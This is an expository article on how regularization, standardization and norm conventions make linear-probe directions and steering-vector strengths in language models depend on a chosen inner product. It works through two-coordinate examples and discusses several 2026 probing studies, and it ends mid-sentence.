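# How regularization and norm conventions make probe directions and steering strengths depend on an inner product

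## What are probes and steering vectors, and what does changing coordinates do to them?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates some property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from the internal numbers a language model computes while processing the text. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to those internal numbers to change the model's behavior. Both techniques belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes safety monitoring as a common production use for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents probes as a promising alternative to monitors that read the text itself, which add delay and computation.

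Researchers usually treat probes and steering vectors as directions: they compare two by the angle between them, scale one to length one, or push a model a fixed distance along it. These angles, lengths and distances depend on an inner product, which is usually the ordinary dot product. Changing the units of the model's activations can change these measurements without changing a classifier's predictions. The choice of units therefore affects which direction a fitting procedure finds and how strong an intervention appears to be.

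### Reading activations and writing to them

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers (a vector) written h. Most current language models are transformers, whose main activations form the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In the four model families studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), these vectors have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. Each entry is one coordinate, and a single coordinate may not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

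A linear probe consists of one weight per coordinate, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. Its score for an activation is

s = w·h + b,

where the dot product w·h multiplies each weight by the matching entry of h and adds up the results. A logistic probe converts the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

so that a score of 0 gives one half, a score of 1 gives 0.73 and a score of −1 gives 0.27. Tsatsos fitted probes of this kind on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the safe ones often contain alarming words (one asks how to kill a Python process). Averaging over the last eight tokens gave one activation per prompt. On types of prompt left out of the fitting, the probes ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 88 to 93 percent of the time.

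Fitting a probe means choosing w and b so that the scores agree with known labels. Let y be +1 for a training example that has the property and −1 for one that lacks it. The logistic loss, which Candès and Sur (2018) analyze in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, is the sum over all examples of

log(1 + e^(−ys)).

An example whose score has magnitude 3 adds about 0.05 to the total if the sign is right and about 3.05 if it is wrong. The best probe has the smallest total. A probe is unpenalized if the fitting procedure minimizes only this total.

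Steering changes the activation, while a probe only reads it. As the model processes a text, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is a coefficient, and the remaining layers run on the result. A common choice for v is the difference in means, δ, which is the average activation over examples with a property minus the average over examples without it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) computed δ from true and false statements about cities. They then added it to the activations of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B while the model judged false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. The intervention scored 0.77.

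### Length, angle and covariance in a two-number example

Vectors with thousands of entries are hard to picture, so suppose a model's activations have only two. Its inputs fall into two equally common classes. The average activation is (0.5, 0.05) for the positive class and (−0.5, −0.05) for the negative class, so the difference in means is δ = (1, 0.1). Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around its average. The standard deviation, the typical size of that variation, is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.1 for the second.

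The gap between the classes is one standard deviation in both coordinates, so they separate the classes equally well, even though the second has smaller values.

The Euclidean length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For δ that is √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and the same direction. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

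Euclidean length treats one unit of every coordinate as equally long. This is a choice, and other inner products define length differently. An inner product uses a matrix M, a square table of numbers that turns one vector into another whose entries are weighted sums of the original entries. The inner product of u and v is u·(Mv), and the squared length of u is u·(Mu). M must be symmetric, and it must also be positive definite, meaning that every nonzero vector has a positive squared length.

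The Euclidean rule is the case where M is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 100 instead, a unit of the second coordinate is ten times as long as a unit of the first. Under that rule, δ has length √2, about 1.414.

The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates (their standard deviations squared). In the example, the covariance within each class has 1 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Covariance is useful for probes because the variance of any score w·h equals w·(Σw).

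### How the two kinds of vector change

A change of coordinates replaces every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. No information is lost, because multiplying by A^(-1) recovers h. Examples include changing the units of one coordinate, rotating the whole space, and mixing coordinates together. Researchers make such changes routinely. Tsatsos standardized the activations before fitting, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The model's own coordinates may also be partly arbitrary, since *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) showed that two models with identical output scores can have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible matrix.

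What happens to a steering vector follows from one line of algebra. The steered activation h + αv turns into

A(h + αv) = Ah + αAv.

Making the same intervention in the new coordinates therefore requires adding Av with the same coefficient, so steering vectors transform as v → Av.

Probe weights obey a different rule. The new weights w' should give each input its old score, so w'·(Ah) must equal w·h for every h. Moving a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other turns it into its transpose Aᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped. Hence w'·(Ah) = (Aᵀw')·h, and this equals w·h for every h only if Aᵀw' = w. Solving for w' gives the rule for probe weights,

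w → A^(-T)w,

where A^(-T) is the inverse of the transpose. The constant b stays as it is. If the change of coordinates also shifts every activation by a fixed vector t, as standardization does, the steering vector is unaffected and the constant becomes b − w'·t.

In the two-number example, let A multiply the second coordinate by 10. The second entry of a steering vector then grows tenfold, and the second weight of a probe shrinks tenfold. Similarly, a shopper who switches from kilograms to grams multiplies the quantity by 1,000 and divides the unit price by 1,000, so the bill stays the same.

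The dot product of a probe with a steering vector, w·v, is therefore also the same in every coordinate system. Adding v to an activation raises the probe's score by exactly w·v.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the difference between the two rules by placing steering vectors in the space of activations and probe weights in its dual, the space of linear functions that take an activation and return a number. Software stores both as arrays of the same size, so it is easy to treat one as the other. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the common practice of adding probe weights to an activation a "basic type mismatch". Rotations don't reveal the problem, because A^(-T) equals A when A is a rotation, so the two rules coincide.

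### Fitting again in the new coordinates

Converting an existing probe to new coordinates is a routine calculation. A separate question is whether training a new probe in those coordinates, on the same examples and labels, gives the same classifier. For the unpenalized logistic loss, answering this takes a short proof.

Each probe (w, b) in the old coordinates corresponds to the probe (A^(-T)w, b) in the new ones. Because A is invertible, this correspondence is one-to-one and covers every probe in both systems. Corresponding probes give every example the same score, and the loss depends on the weights only through the scores, so they also have the same loss. The two coordinate systems therefore have the same set of attainable losses and the same best loss.

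Suppose exactly one finite probe attains the best loss in the old coordinates. Its partner attains the same loss in the new coordinates. If another probe did at least as well there, its own partner would do at least as well as the original probe in the old coordinates, which contradicts the assumption that the best probe is unique. The new fit therefore returns exactly A^(-T)w and b, and every activation keeps its predicted probability, including activations outside the training set. Ding (2024) sets this result as an exercise in the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*.

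The proof needs that single finite optimum, which may not exist. Candès and Sur recount a theorem by Albert and Anderson that a finite optimum exists only if the classes overlap. On separable data, where some linear probe classifies every example correctly, scaling up that probe always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are optimal. There can also be more than one optimum if some weighted sum of the coordinates has the same value on every training example, because adding any multiple of those weights to w and adjusting the constant b to match leaves every training score unchanged.

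Neither condition depends on the coordinates. An invertible matrix cannot make overlapping classes separable or separable classes overlap, a fact Candès and Sur use in their proof. When there are several optima, the pairing maps the whole set in one coordinate system onto the whole set in the other, but which optimum the software returns may depend on the coordinates.

The same argument works for the logistic loss and any other loss that depends on the weights only through the scores. For squared error, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the lowest loss a linear probe can reach. The formula depends on the activations only through one number, computed from the between-class covariance and the total covariance, and an invertible change of coordinates does not change that number.

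The argument relies on allowing every possible weight vector. If a researcher allowed only probes that use the first coordinate, for example, the partner of an allowed probe might be excluded, and the best loss could change. Lee and Kondor make the general point that a restricted family of probes can make a property look readable in one coordinate system and unreadable in another, even though the activations carry the same information in both.

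Two recipes that need no search also follow the rules. The average of the transformed activations is the transformed average, so the difference in means becomes Aδ. It changes as a steering vector should. The other recipe is Fisher's linear discriminant, which uses the weights Σ^(-1)δ, with Σ the covariance within the classes. Under the change of coordinates Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the recipe gives

(AΣAᵀ)^(-1)Aδ = A^(-T)Σ^(-1)A^(-1)Aδ = A^(-T)Σ^(-1)δ,

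which is the rule for probe weights. Fisher's discriminant thus turns a vector of the steering kind into one of the probe kind, and it needs no outside notion of length to do so, because the data supply Σ. Marks and Tegmark use both objects, δ as the candidate direction for truth and Σ^(-1)δ as the weights for classifying new statements from the same source as the training data. They also prove that with unlimited data, and the same covariance in both classes, Σ^(-1)δ has the direction that logistic regression finds.

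### The example, fitted twice

For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, Ding gives the best logistic weights exactly: they are Σ^(-1)δ. School algebra is enough to check this in the two-number example. Take one coordinate with value x, class averages m and −m, and variance V. The logarithm of the ratio between the two bell curves at x is

[(x + m)² − (x − m)²] / 2V = 2mx / V.

So the weight on x is the gap between the class averages, 2m, divided by the variance. The first coordinate has gap 1 and variance 1, so its weight is 1. The second has gap 0.1 and variance 0.01, so its weight is 10. Because the coordinates are independent within each class, their contributions add. The constant b is zero because the classes are equally common and symmetric about the origin.

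The unpenalized probe therefore has weights (1, 10). Its scores average 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a variance of 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 within each. It classifies 76 percent of inputs correctly, and no classifier is more accurate on these classes, because the probe recovers the true probabilities.

If we multiply the second coordinate by 10 and fit again, the difference in means becomes (1, 1), both standard deviations are 1, and the formula gives the weights (1, 1). Applying Aᵀ, which multiplies the second weight by 10, converts these weights back to the original coordinates and gives (1, 10), the same probe as before. An input with activation (0.8, 0.02) scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 with the first probe. In the new coordinates its activation is (0.8, 0.2), and the second probe also gives it 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

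| Quantity | Original coordinates | Second coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means δ | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| Unpenalized probe weights w | (1, 10) | (1, 1) |
| Rise in score from adding δ | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the probe | 76% | 76% |
| Euclidean length of δ | 1.005 | 1.414 |
| Euclidean length of w | 10.05 | 1.414 |
| Cosine similarity of w and δ | 0.198 | 1 |

The values in the lower three rows differ between the two coordinate systems, although the inputs, classes and predictions are the same. The probe is at an angle of about 79 degrees to the difference in means in the original coordinates and parallel to it in the new ones. No experiment on this imaginary model could show which angle is the real one, because the angle depends on the choice of units as well as on the model.

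### Three conventions that depend on the coordinates

The invariance holds as long as no one measures length. Researchers commonly do so when they penalize the length of a probe's weights, constrain a direction to unit length, or steer with a step of fixed size.

The L2 penalty, also known as ridge, adds λ times the squared Euclidean length of the weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength. Partners still have equal losses but can have different penalties. In the example, the weights (1, 10) have squared length 101 and their partner (1, 1) has squared length 2, so the penalty on the same classifier is about fifty times larger in one coordinate system than in the other. Minimizing the loss plus the penalty therefore leads to different classifiers in the two systems. *Fitted value shrinkage* (2023) notes the same defect in ridge-penalized regression. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*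 (2020) notes that an L2 penalty is safe under rotations and reflections, which preserve Euclidean length.

Xu and Liu state that applying an invertible matrix to the activations leaves the minimum probing loss unchanged, but their loss includes L2 penalties, and the statement is true only when the penalty on the weights is zero. For example, after multiplying every activation by a million, weights a million times smaller produce the same scores, and the penalty on them nearly vanishes. Tsatsos fitted a probe on standardized activations using the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, which include a penalty. Dividing each fitted weight by its coordinate's standard deviation then gave a probe for the raw activations with identical scores, as the rule implies. Refitting on the raw activations with the same penalty would in general have given a different probe.

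Constraining a probe's weights w to unit length can affect their direction as well as their scale. For example, the unit-length weights that put the class averages as far apart as possible always point along the difference in means δ, because w·δ is largest when w and δ are parallel. This is in effect the "mean-difference reader" that Tsatsos uses to choose a layer, which scores each activation by projecting it onto δ.

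In the original coordinates of the example, such a probe has weights proportional to (1, 0.1) and an accuracy of 69 percent. In the rescaled coordinates, its weights are proportional to (1, 1), which makes it the best possible probe, with an accuracy of 76 percent. But stretching a coordinate more doesn't guarantee a better probe. If the second coordinate is multiplied by 100 instead of 10, the accuracy falls back to 69 percent.

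The unit-length convention affects steering vectors too. The unit vector along δ is 0.995δ in the original coordinates and 0.707δ in the rescaled ones, so adding one unit along δ is a stronger intervention in the original coordinates.

The remaining convention is a fixed step size. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) divides each steering vector by its Euclidean length and multiplies it by a preset coefficient times the average length of a reference set of activations, so every vector added at a given layer and setting has the same length. In the two-number example, a step of length one raises the probe's score by 1 along the first coordinate and by 10 along the second. After the second coordinate has been multiplied by 10, a step of length one along either coordinate raises the score by 1. Tying the step size to the average activation length does not remove this dependence on coordinates,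 because the average multiplies both steps by the same number. The ratio between their effects is still ten to one in the original coordinates and one to one in the rescaled ones.

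## How does an L2 penalty change the direction a probe finds?

Researchers who probe language models usually add an L2 penalty to the training loss, because activations tend to have thousands of coordinates and the number of labeled examples is often smaller, or not much larger. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found a linear classifier with no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. The penalty gives the logistic loss a finite optimum even on such separable data.

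An L2 penalty can change a probe's direction as well as its length, because it generally shrinks some weights more than others. This also changes how the probe ranks inputs. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would make the probe less confident but leave the ranking unchanged. Which weights shrink most depends on the units of the activations.

### The same penalty in two coordinate systems

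Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix A, fits a penalized probe there and gets the weights w'. The penalty on them is λ w'·w'. In the old coordinates, the probe with the same scores has weights w, where w' = A^(-T)w. Substituting this into the penalty gives

λ w'·w' = λ w·(A^(-1)A^(-T)w) = λ w·(AᵀA)^(-1)w.

Both versions of the probe have the same scores, so they have the same loss. Training with the ordinary L2 penalty in the new coordinates therefore gives the same probe as training with the penalty λ w·(AᵀA)^(-1)w in the old ones.

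In the two-number example, A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, so (AᵀA)^(-1) has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and the penalty becomes λ(w₁² + 0.01w₂²). Setting w₂ = 10 now adds λ to the penalty instead of 100λ.

The matrix M = AᵀA defines an inner product on activations. The squared length of an activation in the new coordinates is (Ah)·(Ah) = h·(Mh), so ordinary length in the new coordinates equals length measured with M in the original ones. The corresponding inner product on weights uses the inverse, M^(-1), because a weight shrinks when its coordinate's values grow. Every positive definite M equals AᵀA for some A. A researcher who chooses coordinates and then applies a standard L2 penalty has therefore chosen an inner product, perhaps without meaning to.

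The L2 penalty is unchanged for every w only if AᵀA is the identity, meaning A is a rotation or reflection. The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is more sensitive. As *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* points out, reordering the coordinates doesn't change it, but some rotations do.

Uniform rescaling is a mild case. If A multiplies every coordinate by the same number c, the penalty becomes (λ/c²) w·w, and a fit with c²λ in the new coordinates returns the original probe. A researcher who tries a wide enough range of λ can still find that probe. But a fixed λ can regularize one model's probe much more strongly than another's, because models' activations differ in scale. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured the average variance per coordinate within classes at a middle layer. It was about 0.01 in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct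 and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma-3-12B-it. A λ of 1 is about 100 times the average variance in the LLaMA model and less than a thousandth of it in the Gemma model.

Tuning λ adjusts for the overall scale of the activations but not for differences in scale among coordinates. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual convention of fitting a logistic loss plus an L2 penalty directly on the activations, with the penalty strength tuned on separate labeled data. Some of its probes may read one layer and others all layers joined end to end. If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's, the same contribution to the score incurs a penalty a hundred times smaller on the larger layer, whatever the value of λ.

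### The penalty as a prior

The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the training labels, so adding λ w·w to the loss is the same as multiplying that probability by e^(−λ w·w). Up to a constant, this factor is the density of independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1/(2λ). The penalized probe therefore has the most probable weights given the training data, if that Gaussian is the prior.

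Applying the penalty after the change of coordinates implies a Gaussian prior on the old weights with covariance AᵀA/(2λ). In the example, this prior gives the second weight a standard deviation ten times that of the first. An L2 penalty with a fixed λ assumes the same typical weight size whatever units the data are in, but someone who expects prices per kilogram to be around 1 should expect prices per gram to be around 0.001.

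Software defaults also imply a prior. Scikit-learn multiplies the summed logistic loss by a constant C, which is 1 by default, and adds half the squared length of the weights. This corresponds to λ = ½ in the notation used here, or a prior standard deviation of 1 for every weight. In the original coordinates of the example, the best probe has weights (1, 10), so its second weight is ten standard deviations from zero. In the rescaled coordinates, the same probe has weights (1, 1), each one standard deviation from zero.

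### From Fisher's direction to the difference in means

Ridge regression, which fits a linear score to numerical targets by penalized least squares, shows where the penalty takes the direction, because its solution is a formula. Let the target y be +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and choose w and b to minimize the average of (w·h + b − y)² plus λ w·w. If the classes are equally common, setting the derivatives to zero gives

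(Σ + ¼δδᵀ + λI)w = ½δ,

where Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and ¼δδᵀ is the additional covariance due to the gap between the class averages. The matrix δδᵀ turns every vector into a multiple of δ. So if w is proportional to (Σ + λI)^(-1)δ, both parts of the left side are multiples of δ, as the equation requires. The solution therefore has the direction

(Σ + λI)^(-1)δ.

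Unequal classes change the numbers ¼ and ½ but not this direction.

With λ = 0, the formula (Σ + λI)^(-1)δ gives Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ^(-1)δ. As λ grows past every variance in Σ, the direction approaches δ, the difference in means. When the coordinates vary independently, each weight is proportional to the gap between the class averages divided by the variance plus λ. The penalty therefore barely changes the weight of a coordinate whose variance is far above λ, while the weight of a coordinate whose variance is far below λ hardly depends on that variance.

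In the example, the gaps are 1 and 0.1 and the variances are 1 and 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the first weight shrinks by 9 percent, from 1 to 1/1.1, and the second shrinks by 91 percent, from 10 to 0.1/0.11. Both weights are then about 0.91, so the direction turns from 84 degrees to 45 degrees from the first coordinate axis.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probe still separates the classes after the penalty changes its direction. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The difference between the two scores has mean w·δ and variance 2w·(Σw).

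| λ | Weights, scaled so that the first is 1 | Angle from the first axis | AUROC | AUROC if the penalty is applied after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 84° | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | (1, 5.05) | 79° | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 1 | (1, 0.20) | 11° | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| limit as λ → ∞ | (1, 0.1) | 6° | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The last column is constant because in the rescaled coordinates Σ is the identity and δ is (1, 1). The formula gives (1, 1)/(1 + λ), so the penalty shrinks both weights equally and the direction does not change.

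Most probes are logistic, so it matters how closely penalized logistic regression follows this path. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, it follows the path exactly. Write the objective as the average logistic loss plus λ w·w. At the optimum, the average of (t − p)h equals 2λw, where t is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones and p is the predicted probability. Stein's identity, a standard result about averages of Gaussian variables, turns the left side into aδ − cΣw. Here a is a positive number and c is the average of p(1 − p). Solving for w gives

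w = a(cΣ + 2λI)^(-1)δ,

which has the direction (Σ + (2λ/c)I)^(-1)δ. The logistic probe is thus on the same path as ridge regression but farther along it. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, its effective penalty is at least eight times λ.

The example also shows roughly how strong scikit-learn's default penalty is. The software sums the loss over n examples, so its effective penalty is 1/(cn). Ignoring sampling noise, about 50 training examples would put the probe near 45 degrees in the example's original coordinates, and 5,000 would put it within one degree of Fisher's direction. Adding data therefore changes the probe's direction even if the classes and the software settings stay the same.

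For data that are not Gaussian, a strong penalty still pushes the probe toward δ. The weights are then tiny and every predicted probability is close to the base rate, so the average of (t − p)h is nearly a multiple of δ. As the penalty weakens, the probe approaches the unpenalized probe, if one exists. On separable data, as Sadeghi and Becker note, a trained logistic probe instead approaches the direction with the widest margin between the classes. For this reason, they limit their conclusions to the formula.

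Ridge regression on labels can also classify well. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019) proves that, for ridge-penalized classifiers on mixtures of two Gaussian classes in high dimensions, the squared loss with a well-chosen λ gives the lowest classification error among smooth convex losses.

### How far real probes turn

Sadeghi and Becker computed (Σ + λI)^(-1)δ in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-it and Qwen3.5-9B, estimating δ and Σ from true and false answers to questions and from positive and negative reviews. They used 13 values of λ, from a thousandth to a thousand times τ, the average variance per coordinate. On new examples, the AUROC was highest near λ = τ, at 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference in means, δ. Near the probe end of the path, where λ is small, the directions had a cosine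 similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, or angles of roughly 63 to 75 degrees.

In the two-number example, by contrast, every positive λ lowers the AUROC, but that example takes Σ as known. Sadeghi and Becker had to estimate a matrix with thousands of rows from fewer examples than rows, so their estimate has no inverse and Fisher's direction isn't available. Their formula is equivalent to a method from the statistician Jerome Friedman, which mixes the estimated covariance with a spherical covariance that has the same total variance. The two get equal weight at λ = τ. The second covariance is spherical only in the chosen coordinates, so the mixture relies on the Euclidean inner product wherever there is too little data to estimate the covariance.

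In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain why an L2 penalty can help. They analyze regression probes, which predict a number, along the principal components, the uncorrelated axes of the activations. The weight on a component is its covariance with the target divided by σ² + λ/n, where σ² is the component's variance and n is the number of examples. Even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically of a size proportional to σ/√n. Without a penalty, the resulting weight is proportional to 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as the variance shrinks, whereas with a penalty it goes to zero.

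Emneby and colleagues tested this on the birth years of named people, using 8,000 prompts and the 4,096 coordinates of layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance with the birth year was within three standard errors of zero. They compared each probe with a reference direction trained separately to change the decade the model predicts. The unpenalized probe lay 84.7 degrees from the reference. As λ grew, the probe turned steadily toward the reference and then away again. The λ that worked best for editing the model's prediction was 10,000, which gave an angle of 26.3 degrees. In a separate check with a fifth of the data held out, the unpenalized probe's squared error was 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on the held-out data, while the penalized probe's was 0.27 and 0.28.

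An L2 penalty can change the direction a probe finds even without sampling noise. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, Emneby and colleagues fit probes to every sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. The unpenalized probe's plane was 89.8 degrees from the reference plane, compared with 28.9 degrees with the best penalty.

These gains depend on the coordinates. With λ = 10,000 and n = 8,000, the penalty adds 1.25 to each variance, which is 125 times the variance of a component at 0.01 but negligible next to the largest variance, 25,570. If Emneby and colleagues had first rescaled every component to variance 1, the penalty would have divided every weight by 2.25 and left the probe at 84.7 degrees. Their result is therefore evidence that the raw coordinates of Llama-2-7B carry useful information, since the components with little variance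 in those coordinates were mostly ones the model did not use for this task.

An L2 penalty can change a probe's direction substantially while barely affecting its accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with C at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and infinity, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty and infinity means none. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000. For each probe, they listed the 30 features with the largest weights, where features are learned directions that the study uses to decompose activations. Judging by the reported overlap scores, the list shared 23 features with the unpenalized probe's list at C = 1, 18 at C = 0.1 and only 4 at C = 0.01. Tiwari and colleagues dropped the logistic probe from their main analysis because the features it relied on depended on the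 choice of C.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar stability in accuracy for TabPFNv2, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. Across 45 datasets, average probe accuracy at each layer changed by at most 0.012 when C went from 1 to 0.1 or 10. The paper attributes the pattern across layers to the representation rather than the probe fit, which is reasonable for accuracy. Given the Gemma results, a similar conclusion about directions would need its own test.

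The ends of the path can also differ in accuracy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes probes that predict which instruction Llama-3.1-8B will follow when the user's and system's instructions conflict. At its best layer, the difference in means reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81. The covariance-adjusted direction reached 0.97 and a logistic probe 0.92, each at a different layer.

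### Standardization and whitening as choices of metric

Standardizing activations looks like housekeeping, but under an L2 penalty it replaces one inner product with another. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation s_j is a change of coordinates with 1/s_j on the diagonal of A, so (AᵀA)^(-1) has s_j² on its diagonal. In the raw coordinates the penalty is

λ(s₁²w₁² + s₂²w₂² + …).

The product s_j·w_j is the standard deviation of coordinate j's contribution to the score. A standardized penalty therefore depends on how much each coordinate moves the score, while a raw penalty depends on the size of each weight and so favors coordinates with large values. In the two-number example, the standard deviations over both classes together are 1.118 and 0.1118, so standardizing gives the rescaled coordinates up to a uniform factor, and the direction stays at (1, 10) for every λ.

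Whitening also removes the correlations. It multiplies activations by A = Σ^(-1/2), which makes their covariance the identity. Then (AᵀA)^(-1) is Σ, so the penalty is λ w·(Σw), which is λ times the variance of the score.

The two differ when coordinates are correlated, and correlation depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the example's activations by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2. Standardizing now changes very little because the variances, 0.66 and 0.61, are already close. A strong penalty then takes the ridge-regression probe to within about 2 degrees of the difference in means. The probe's AUROC is 0.76, but it would have been 0.84 if the researcher had standardized before rotating.

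Rotating raw activations doesn't change the effect of an L2 penalty, but changing their units does. Standardizing the activations first removes the dependence on units but makes the penalty's effect depend on rotation. That dependence matters if a model's axes aren't special, and Lee and Kondor's result on the final layer suggests they may not be. Whitening removes both kinds of dependence, but a ridge penalty has much less effect on whitened data.

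### A tuned penalty in practice

Gao and colleagues combine standardization with a tuned penalty in a procedure called RAPTOR (ridge-adaptive logistic probe). For each model, layer and concept, they standardize the activations using means and standard deviations from the training examples. They fit logistic probes with 100 penalty strengths, from a hundredth of the scikit-learn default to 10,000 times the default, and keep the strength whose probe is most accurate on a validation set. Then they refit on the training and validation examples together, convert the weights back to raw coordinates, and scale the result to unit length. They also use this vector for steering.

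They compared RAPTOR with four alternatives on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The six datasets covered topics such as sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and factual claims. Two of the alternatives were the same logistic probe with its penalty fixed at the scikit-learn default and the plain difference in means. The other two were GCS, which models a concept as a Gaussian distribution over directions, and xRFM, a nonlinear method.

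| Method | Accuracy at the best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Coordinates in which its directions were compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 81.9% | raw |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 81.9% | standardized |
| GCS | 84.9% | 78.5% | raw |
| Fixed penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% | raw |
| Difference in means | 82.7% | 74.7% | raw |

Tuning the penalty thus gained about 3 percentage points over the default. RAPTOR's small lead over xRFM is sensitive to how the data are split. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual claims, RAPTOR led by 1.94 points at the best layer when claims about the same subject could appear in both training and test data. When Gao and colleagues put all claims about a subject in either the training or the test data, the lead shrank to 0.01 points.

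Their second measure was directional stability. They fitted each layer's direction 20 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the training and validation examples. The stability score is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of these directions. They tested three models on six datasets, for a total of 18 settings and 768 layers. The median layer-averaged score was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty, and RAPTOR scored higher in 15 of the 18 settings.

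A stronger penalty moves the probe from Fisher's direction toward the difference in means, which helps explain this. An average over many examples changes little when a fifth of them are removed, whereas the inverse of an estimated covariance can change a lot. Accordingly, the difference in means was more stable on average than RAPTOR, although it was also the least accurate method. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a direction that ignored the data would score 1.

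The scores also depend on an inner product. Gao and colleagues left the xRFM directions in standardized coordinates and compared all the others in raw ones, so their finding that RAPTOR is more stable than xRFM compares cosine similarities computed under different inner products. In the two-number example, if two fits give the weights (1, 1) and (0.5, 1) in the rescaled coordinates, their cosine similarity is 0.95. In the original coordinates, the same probes are (1, 10) and (0.5, 10), and their cosine similarity is 0.999. A method can therefore look more stable because of the coordinates the researcher uses. The comparison between 0.90 and 0.81 doesn't have this problem because both sets of directions were in raw coordinates, though both numbers would change under another inner product.

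Gao and colleagues also analyzed an idealized case in which the coordinates are independent Gaussians of equal variance and the labels follow a true logistic probe. The fitted direction then has a component of size α along the true direction and a perpendicular component of size σ, which comes from sampling noise. Two fits on independent data have a cosine similarity of about α²/(α² + σ²). Both α and σ depend on the penalty strength. Because the true covariance is a multiple of the identity, the penalty would not change the probe's direction with unlimited data. With finite data, it changes the direction only because the sample covariance differs from the true one.

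### Penalties that do not depend on the coordinates

The result depends on the coordinates because of the penalty, since any invertible change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps the set of linear probes with a constant term onto itself. Lee and Kondor prove that the only finite-dimensional families of scores with this property are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, and these probes are the degree-one case. If the penalty were transformed by the same rule, the whole procedure would be independent of the coordinates.

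The whitening penalty λ w·(Σw) is the same for a given probe in every coordinate system if the researcher recomputes Σ in each one, because w·(Σw) is the variance of the probe's score, which does not depend on the coordinates. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on w with covariance proportional to Σ^(-1), which statisticians call Zellner's g-prior.

In ridge regression, however, this penalty never turns the probe. The term λΣ takes the place of λI in the earlier equation, which becomes

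((1 + λ)Σ + ¼δδᵀ)w = ½δ.

By the same reasoning as before, w has the direction ((1 + λ)Σ)^(-1)δ. The factor 1 + λ changes only the length of w, so w has Fisher's direction for every λ. The same holds if Σ is the covariance over both classes together. The penalty makes the probe less confident but doesn't make its direction more stable. In the stability test from RAPTOR, each of the 20 fits would have the direction it would have had without a penalty, so the score would be the same for every λ.

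Logistic regression has another invariant option. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds

½ log det(XᵀWX)

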